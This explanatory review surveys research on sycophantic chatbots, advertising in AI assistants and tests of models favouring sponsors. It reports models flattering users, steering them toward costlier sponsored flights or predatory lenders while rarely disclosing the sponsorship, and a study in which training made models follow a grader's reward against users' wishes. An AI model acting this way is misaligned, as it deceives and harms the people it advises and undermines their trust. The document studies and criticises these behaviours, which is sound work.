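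But the evidence is thin. All the participants were students under 30, only 33 of them read each conversation, and there was only one conversation of each kind. They rated their own humility, mostly near the top of the scale. The difference between the correlations for accurate advice and strong pseudoscience was not statistically significant, although an analysis that combined both kinds of pseudoscience did find a significant difference. Education or scientific literacy could also explain the pattern, and Rządeczka and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Even if the pattern holds up, it concerns false claims, so humility might not help a saver whose chatbot gives her only true reasons for buying the wrong fund.

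### Why agreeable advice passes the check

People usually check advice against what they already believe. Sycophantic advice passes this check even when those beliefs are wrong, because the chatbot has adapted the advice to fit them.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, demonstrated the problem with a number game adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Their 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them more examples over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people first guess a narrower one, such as even numbers that go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 seems to confirm that guess, although it fits the true rule just as well.

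Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" but thinks "any even numbers" is equally likely, and that only 1 in 20 random sequences of even numbers go up by two. If she takes 8-10-12 for a random example of the rule, her confidence in her guess should rise from 50 to about 95 percent. But if the chatbot picked the sequence because it matched her guess, she would have seen it under either rule, so her confidence should stay at 50 percent. Batista and Griffiths showed mathematically that even a perfectly rational person who mistakes such examples for independent evidence will grow surer of her guess without getting closer to the truth.

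In the experiment, 29.5 percent of participants who saw random even numbers found the rule, compared with 5.9 percent of those who used the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Praise alone seemed to do less harm, as 11.8 percent found the rule with a version that was instructed to praise their thinking but given no guidance on which examples to use. The ordinary chatbot may have chosen matching examples because they are a natural way to illustrate a guess, rather than to please anyone, but the effect on participants is the same.

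*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a more reassuring result across a wider range of choices. Its 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating taxes and sharing money with a stranger. They said which way they leaned, then either decided alone or first discussed the task with a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning.

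Despite that slant, the chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between people who decided alone. If people had taken the slant at face value, the two sides should have ended up further apart, as 82 percent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted. Participants also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 percent and this benefit all but disappeared, but the two sides still did not end up significantly further apart than without advice.

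Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, just as a receiver who knows an advisor's bias can subtract it. On this account, people are calibrated to the sycophancy they are used to, and an unusually sycophantic chatbot still sways them. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot brought opposing decisions closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than it did among less frequent users. But the evidence is indirect, because participants could have learned from the chatbot without correcting for flattery. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the participant's leaning, and it also supplied useful facts. In the number game, by contrast, a matching example gave participants nothing to learn from.

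Other evidence casts doubt on whether people reliably recognise sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and the vast majority could not tell them apart. Five noticed small differences but put them down to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. One who did notice said that agreement made them take the answers "with a grain of salt". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users in online discussions who similarly concluded that praise is meaningless from a chatbot that validates any position. Serious concerns appeared in only about 9 percent of the discussions, and some users welcomed the validation.

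Many people also like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9 percent higher in quality than a less agreeable model's, and trusted its ability and integrity more. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. The studies are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much.

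A user can still learn from a sycophantic chatbot if she knows how often it agrees. Suppose it agrees with 90 percent of correct opinions and 60 percent of mistaken ones. If she is 50 percent sure of her opinion, its agreement should raise her confidence to only 60 percent, while its disagreement should lower it to 20 percent. Its disagreement deserves far more weight than its agreement, just as an advisor's recommendation deserves more weight when it goes against the advisor's own interest.

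### Designs that try to make people check

Designers can add steps or information that prompt users to check advice. Experiments have mostly tested these designs with advisors that were inaccurate rather than self-interested, so designs that worked in those experiments may not help when an advisor steers users toward its own interests.

| Design | How it is meant to help | Main cost or weakness | Advisors in the experiments |
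|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | The user has a view of her own to compare | Takes time, and a sycophantic chatbot can echo the answer | Inaccurate, sycophantic and hidden-goal, but without a comparison group that skipped the step |
| Required check of the evidence | The user has to read the sources | A source that seems to fit can make wrong advice more convincing | Inaccurate |
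| Stated uncertainty | The user knows where to check | Words are vague, and the stated confidence may be wrong | Tests of models' statements, not of users' decisions |
| Disclosure of accuracy | The user stops overestimating the system | Someone has to measure it, and it does not reveal slant | Inaccurate |
| Side-by-side comparison | The user sees the alternatives | More to read, and the order can mislead | Inaccurate, and self-interested when the advisor wrote the comparison |
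| Second independent advisor | Disagreement reveals a problem | Takes time, and the second advisor may share the first one's bias | Inaccurate |

People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice have something to check the advice against. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65 percent of the time, which is far from blind deference but still means giving up about a third of those correct answers. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show how much that step contributed.

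Experiments with advisors whose interests differ from the user's have the same gap. Participants in the hidden-goal study by Sabour and colleagues and in the city-budget experiment also answered first, and the assistants still swayed many of them. Answering first was not enough to prevent steering, though people might have moved further without it.

The interface should also hide the user's first answer from the model. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the suggested opening message stated which way the participant was leaning, and the chatbot then favoured arguments for that side. If an interface asks for the user's opinion and passes it to a sycophantic model, the model can use it to flatter her.

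Other steps force users to spend time on the content, for example by making them wait, write down a reason or examine the sources. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

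These numbers are small, and the causation may run both ways, because physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result shows why a required check can backfire, since people trust advice more once it has passed. The AI in this study was merely mistaken, but a sponsored chatbot could cite only the real sources that favour the sponsor's product.

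A chatbot that says when it is unsure could direct the user's limited attention to the answers that most need checking, but only if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, tested five commercial models and found that their stated confidence could be off by as much as 44 percentage points on average. They also describe a 2025 test in which ChatGPT misidentified the sources of news excerpts 67 percent of the time but hedged in only 7.5 percent of its answers. Newer models may do better, but words such as "possible" are still a poor guide, because people in the studies Ulmer and colleagues review used or understood that word to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent.

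Hedging has a drawback for the advisor too, since confident speakers are often more persuasive at first. They lose credibility once people find out they were wrong, but a saver may never find out that she bought the worse fund. An operator could therefore gain by having its chatbot sound sure about the promoted product and doubtful about its rivals. Similarly, the chatbots in the book experiment attached more caveats to the unsponsored books.

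Telling people how often an AI is right works well when they have been overestimating it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. Participants earned money for picking the honest one. After making their own guess, they could keep it or switch to the AI's. The AI was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the group, while a random guess would be right 33 percent of the time.

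When participants did not know how accurate the AI was, they did significantly worse with its worst version than they had alone. Disclosing the accuracy prevented this. The best version improved their guesses whether or not they knew its accuracy, so disclosure did not deter people from using good advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the harm to participants overestimating how well AI could spot lies and therefore relying too much on the weaker versions.

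Unlike the contestants, the AI had no motive to deceive. An accuracy figure could be misleading when the advisor is self-interested. The bank could truthfully advertise that its chatbot's underlying model was 99 percent accurate, even if the model was tested without the instructions to promote a fund. To detect steering, a regulator or customer would need accuracy figures for the chatbot as deployed, broken down by which product earns the bank more.

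**Side-by-side comparison.** Showing users several options together should make it harder for an advisor to hide the best one. In medicine, these options usually appear as a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

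| Advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list of diagnoses were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis at the top of it, possibly because a ranked list looks as if the AI has already compared the options. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, perhaps because radiologists could see where it went wrong. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80 percent of its diagnoses correct compared with 65 percent of the top entries in its lists. In cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning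 had no significant advantage.

Other trials give less reason to rely on explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

A comparison is also less useful when the advisor who writes it has a stake in the user's choice. The persuading chatbots in the book experiment described the rival books as well as the sponsored ones, so seeing five books together gave shoppers little protection. A comparison protects the user better if she, or someone with no stake, chooses what goes into it. For the two funds, the useful comparison is how much money each would leave her with, given the amount she plans to pay in.

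A second opinion can reveal a problem that the user could not have found herself, as long as the two advisors don't share the same weakness. In the two-card example, an advisor without a commission is right 80 percent of the time. When two such advisors independently make the same recommendation, they are right about 94 percent of the time. But if a user asks two chatbots that follow the same bank's instructions, the second answer adds nothing to the first.

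*AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. The trial concerned accuracy, and nobody in it had a reason to steer the diagnosis.

Different companies' chatbots may not be independent either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment, each of which stated a leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. A saver who tells a second chatbot that she is leaning toward Fund A may therefore get the same answer and mistake it for confirmation. She would learn more by describing both funds without saying which one she prefers. If the second chatbot then disagrees with the bank's, she still has to work out which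 is right, but she knows she needs to compare the fees.

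## Deployed assistants and tests of their behaviour

In most of the experiments with slanted chatbots, researchers wrote the instructions that produced the slant. Companies that offer assistants to the public can write such instructions too, and some now earn money from advertisers as well as subscribers. The best-documented case is ChatGPT, which shows labelled ads below its answers. OpenAI says the ads do not affect the answers.

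### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States. The ads would appear at the bottom of answers for users on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The test began on 9 February. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for recipe ideas and sees an ad for a grocery delivery service after the answer.

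OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company promises to label every ad as sponsored and separate it visually from the answer. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads, but says that advertisers never see the chats. Users on the free plan can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

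EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes ChatGPT's reply and another that turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to nominate candidates.

The labels vary a little. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by NAI, an association of advertising technology companies, includes screenshots from May 2026. One shows a Hilton ad, marked as sponsored, below an answer about what to see in Washington. Another ad has a link to information about ads and personalisation, but the Hilton ad does not, so users must open a menu to learn more. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a larger visual format, which can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

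The rules on where ads may appear, and who may buy them, have changed several times. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lists the changes.

| 2026 | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI publishes its first ad policies |
| April | Conversations about medical, legal or financial advice are no longer off limits by default |
| July | The policies specify which health and finance products are eligible, and in which countries |
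| August | Licensed legal services may advertise in the United States |
| September | OpenAI clarifies that it may decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |

In the United States, OpenAI may now approve ads, case by case, for products and services such as personal loans, credit cards, brokerages, health insurance and dietary supplements. A saver who asks ChatGPT to compare index funds could therefore see an ad for a brokerage under the answer. OpenAI still bars political ads, and it shows no ads in conversations where someone reveals, for example, a serious illness or serious financial hardship.

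A user who relied on OpenAI's original announcement would not know all this. In August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out that the announcement still said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics".

### How often ads appear and who sees them

Estimates of how often ChatGPT shows ads depend heavily on what people ask it. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the marketing company Evertune reviewed more than 400,000 responses and found ads on about 13 percent of them. The rate was lowest for questions about games, at 6.7 percent. SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, tried 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July and got an ad on 25.9 percent of them. About one ad in seven fitted its own prompt no better than a prompt picked at random.

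Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees the ads. They and Ro Encarnación had audited the ads using 91 simulated accounts, which represented people from neighbourhoods that differed in income and racial make-up. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads, fewer than three per hundred conversations. The ads came from 191 advertisers, mostly promoted a company rather than one product, and were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers.

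Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income was associated with about 2 percent lower odds of receiving an ad. If that held across a wide range of incomes, an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have a little over a third of the odds of receiving one. The researchers could not tell whether advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or something about the simulated conversations caused the difference. They found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

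The gap in exposure may be even larger outside the audit, because people with less money are probably less likely to pay for an ad-free plan.

### An ad beside an answer and persuasion within it

A user can deal with an ad below an answer fairly easily, because it names the company that wants her money and she can ignore it and still use the answer. When a chatbot promotes a product within its answer, as in the book and fund experiments, she can't separate the two, and most shoppers in the book experiment didn't notice the promotion. The spread of ads below answers in ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that the steering studied in laboratories is happening there.

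Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to care what its users buy. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that clear labels do little to protect users from subtler bias in the answers, because users can't see the training or check whether OpenAI has adjusted the answers to favour a product.

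Keeping the two systems apart addresses the most direct worry, that an advertiser could pay to change a reply, but it can't rule out slower effects. If conversations about shopping earn money and conversations about poetry don't, a company might gradually train its assistant to bring up shopping more often. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting it. Ad labels may also lead ChatGPT users to conclude that everything unlabelled is disinterested, and to assume the same of other companies' chatbots, where it may be false.

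*Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising through the tools that AI models use, contrasts ChatGPT's ads, which appear below the answer, with ads that the model reads in the output of an outside tool, such as a product search. An ad of the second kind could affect a recommendation even if the company running the assistant had no wish to promote anything, and the user might see only the recommendation.

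Other companies have made different choices:

- Google began showing ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on phones in the United States in October 2024, and extended them to desktop computers in May 2025. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reports a November count that also covers AI Mode, its conversational search. In January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.
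- Microsoft's Copilot already carried ads before ChatGPT did, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.
- Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that its shopping assistant, Rufus, could show their ads and might write accompanying text to suit the conversation. This comes closer to the book experiment, since the assistant helps to make the pitch.
- Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI.
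- Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode both show ads on 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries. However, SE Ranking tested AI Mode with keywords it had picked to trigger Google ads, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

### When an assistant consults its owner's opinions

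Grok is also a well-documented case of an assistant reflecting its owner's views. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts on X before giving its opinion on a contested subject. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's posts about the conflict and then answered "Israel".

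Willison found no instruction in Grok's system prompt to consult Musk. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, identified xAI as its maker, and looked up what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of xAI or Musk.

Users could detect this influence because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had picked up the same opinions in training could give the same one-word answer without a visible search. The case also suggests that a slant can arise without an order from the owner. By xAI's account nobody gave one, and a user who read the whole system prompt would have found nothing suspicious in it.

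Training can make a model act against its users' wishes even when no sponsor or owner is involved. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader, which scores a model's answers during training, would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. The public never used these versions, so the experiment shows that training can create this tendency but not how strong it is in products.

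### What models do when a company asks them to favour a sponsor

A company could get its assistant to promote sponsors without training a new model. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 existing models behave when the system prompt merely encourages them to put sponsors first.

The models played a booking assistant for a travel company that earned commissions from some airlines. A user asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers worded the instruction to favour sponsored flights as a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial to cancel out any preference for particular brands. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

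Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rates for some of the best-known models varied widely:

| Model | How often it recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Travellers would rarely know which of these models a booking site's chatbot uses, so even if they knew about the commission, they could not tell how sceptical to be of its advice.

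The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose details suggested they were well off (64 percent of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (49 percent). Overpaying matters less to rich travellers, but they still gain nothing from it. This variation makes bias harder to detect by comparing answers, because when two people ask the same question and get different advice, the difference may look tailored to each user's needs.

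In a second test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the assistant to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten, and Grok 4.1 did so every time. The models rarely lied about the flights, but some described the sponsored one much more favourably. Qwen 3 Next left out prices in roughly a quarter of the cases where showing them would have made the sponsored flight look bad.

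Few of the models told the user about the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 percent. Claude was the least likely of the five models in the table to recommend the worse flight, yet it almost never gave the user the information she would need to be vigilant. A company that wanted a low rate of steering and a high rate of disclosure would therefore have to test for each separately.

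The most worrying results involved harmful products. When a user in financial trouble asked for help and the sponsors were predatory lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor 71 percent of the time.

The tests involved no human users, and all five companies behind the models in the table have since released newer ones. The tests used laboratory prompts, so they don't show how any real company writes its prompts, and they aren't evidence against OpenAI's statement that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. But companies such as Expedia, Booking.com and Amazon already run assistants that recommend things on their own platforms, and the tests show that a short, polite request in the prompt could be enough to slant such an assistant's recommendations.

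### Asking for a table

Users may have a simple defence: asking the assistant for a neutral comparison table before it recommends anything. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, then added a short request for such a table to the user's message. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, on a similar schedule.

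The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight an average of 46.9 percent of the time without the request and 1.0 percent with it. The average for the two OpenAI models fell from 53.0 percent to zero.

One likely reason is that a model bases each part of its answer on what it has already written. Once it has listed similar flights at $1,300 and $600 side by side, it is unlikely to recommend the more expensive one. The word "neutral" may also have helped, because it gave the model a direct request from the user to weigh against a vague one from the company.

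A user can ask for a table every time, without suspecting anything, and the request protects her whether the assistant is biased or careless. Asking for one is a form of content checking that makes up for missing motive vigilance.

The table suited the flights particularly well, though, because the two options differed mainly in price and could be compared on one number. With a table of the two index funds' fees, the saver would still have to work out what the fees add up to for her own payments. The instruction was also mild. The chatbot in the fund experiment was told never to abandon its assigned fund. An operator could similarly tell its assistant which columns to include or leave out, so a table may not help users when the prompt is written with tables in mind.

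Harmful products are the main exception. When a user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, the ten open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier, Sopa and colleagues argue that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would contain this problem, which leaves the models' safety training. A comparison helps only if it includes a good option, and a table of three payday lenders might make borrowing from one look like a considered choice.

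### Disclosure rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, including advertising. Wu and colleagues point out that the commission treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but doesn't disclose that payment affected the order. The commission also objects to hidden fees and unfair price comparisons. A travel company whose chatbot behaved like the models in the flight test could therefore be breaking the law, even if the company never told the chatbot to hide the sponsorship.

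Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark each ad clearly, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and explain the main reasons why a user is seeing it. Article 39 requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public archive of their ads. Article 26 applies to services that spread their users' content to the public, so lawyers can dispute whether it covers a private conversation with a chatbot. The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies more widely, and prohibits a business from hiding the commercial purpose of what it tells a consumer when hiding it is likely to change the consumer's decision.

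Besides its disclosure rule for chatbots, the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban probably would not cover an assistant that recommends a slightly worse index fund.

Advertising rules deal with payment, so they don't cover some incentives that diverge from the user's interests. Nobody paid for Grok to look up Musk's posts, for example, so an ad label would not have applied to its answer. The rules also require a company to disclose that an interest exists, but not how much it changed the advice, which the user would need to know to judge how far to trust that advice.

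### What clicks, audits and complaints leave out

Most information about how users react to ads in chatbots comes from the companies that sell or track the ads. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ad pilot had shown no effect on "consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed the ads. Trust would stay level whether users had correctly concluded that the answers were independent of the ads or had never thought about it. In Forrester's poll of 409 users, 83 percent said they would keep using free chatbots that carried ads, but people can put up with ads while being very suspicious of them.

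Clicks and sales are no easier to interpret. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that shops earn far less from a visitor who arrives through a ChatGPT ad than from one who arrives through a Google search ad. Distrust may be part of the reason, but people in the middle of a chat may not be ready to buy, and many of the ads are off topic. Someone who clicks may still know that she is looking at an ad. When the promotion is inside the answer, there may be no ad to click on, and Tang and colleagues warn that a model could serve an advertiser's strategy without mentioning a brand.

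Audits record what a product shows, but they can't measure what users believe when the accounts are simulated. Audits work well for labelled ads, which an auditor can count. Slanted answers are harder to detect because the auditor would need to know what the assistant would have said without the commercial interest. The auditor could compare answers to the same questions on plans with and without ads, but the plans may run on different models, so the ads may not explain any differences.

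Even with full control of the prompt, researchers can misjudge what a user would have seen. In an early version of their test, Maier, Sopa and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers for disclosure. The grader also had access to the assistant's private reasoning, and it counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of concealment was therefore 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent implied by the original study. Results also go out of date. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 percent of their trials, compared with about 71 percent implied by the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies.

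Users complain only when they notice something wrong. OpenAI lets users report an ad that seems misleading, but a user who trusts a slanted answer won't know to report it. The number of complaints therefore depends partly on how clumsily an assistant steers people, and one that does it well might attract none.

Operators could learn more by running experiments on their own products. OpenAI, for instance, could withhold ads from a random group of users, ask both groups whether they thought a sponsor had influenced the answer, and compare their later choices. This would show whether ads make people more wary of ChatGPT's advice in general. A company could test whether users can tell slanted advice from honest advice only by giving some of them slanted advice, which it could hardly do without their consent.
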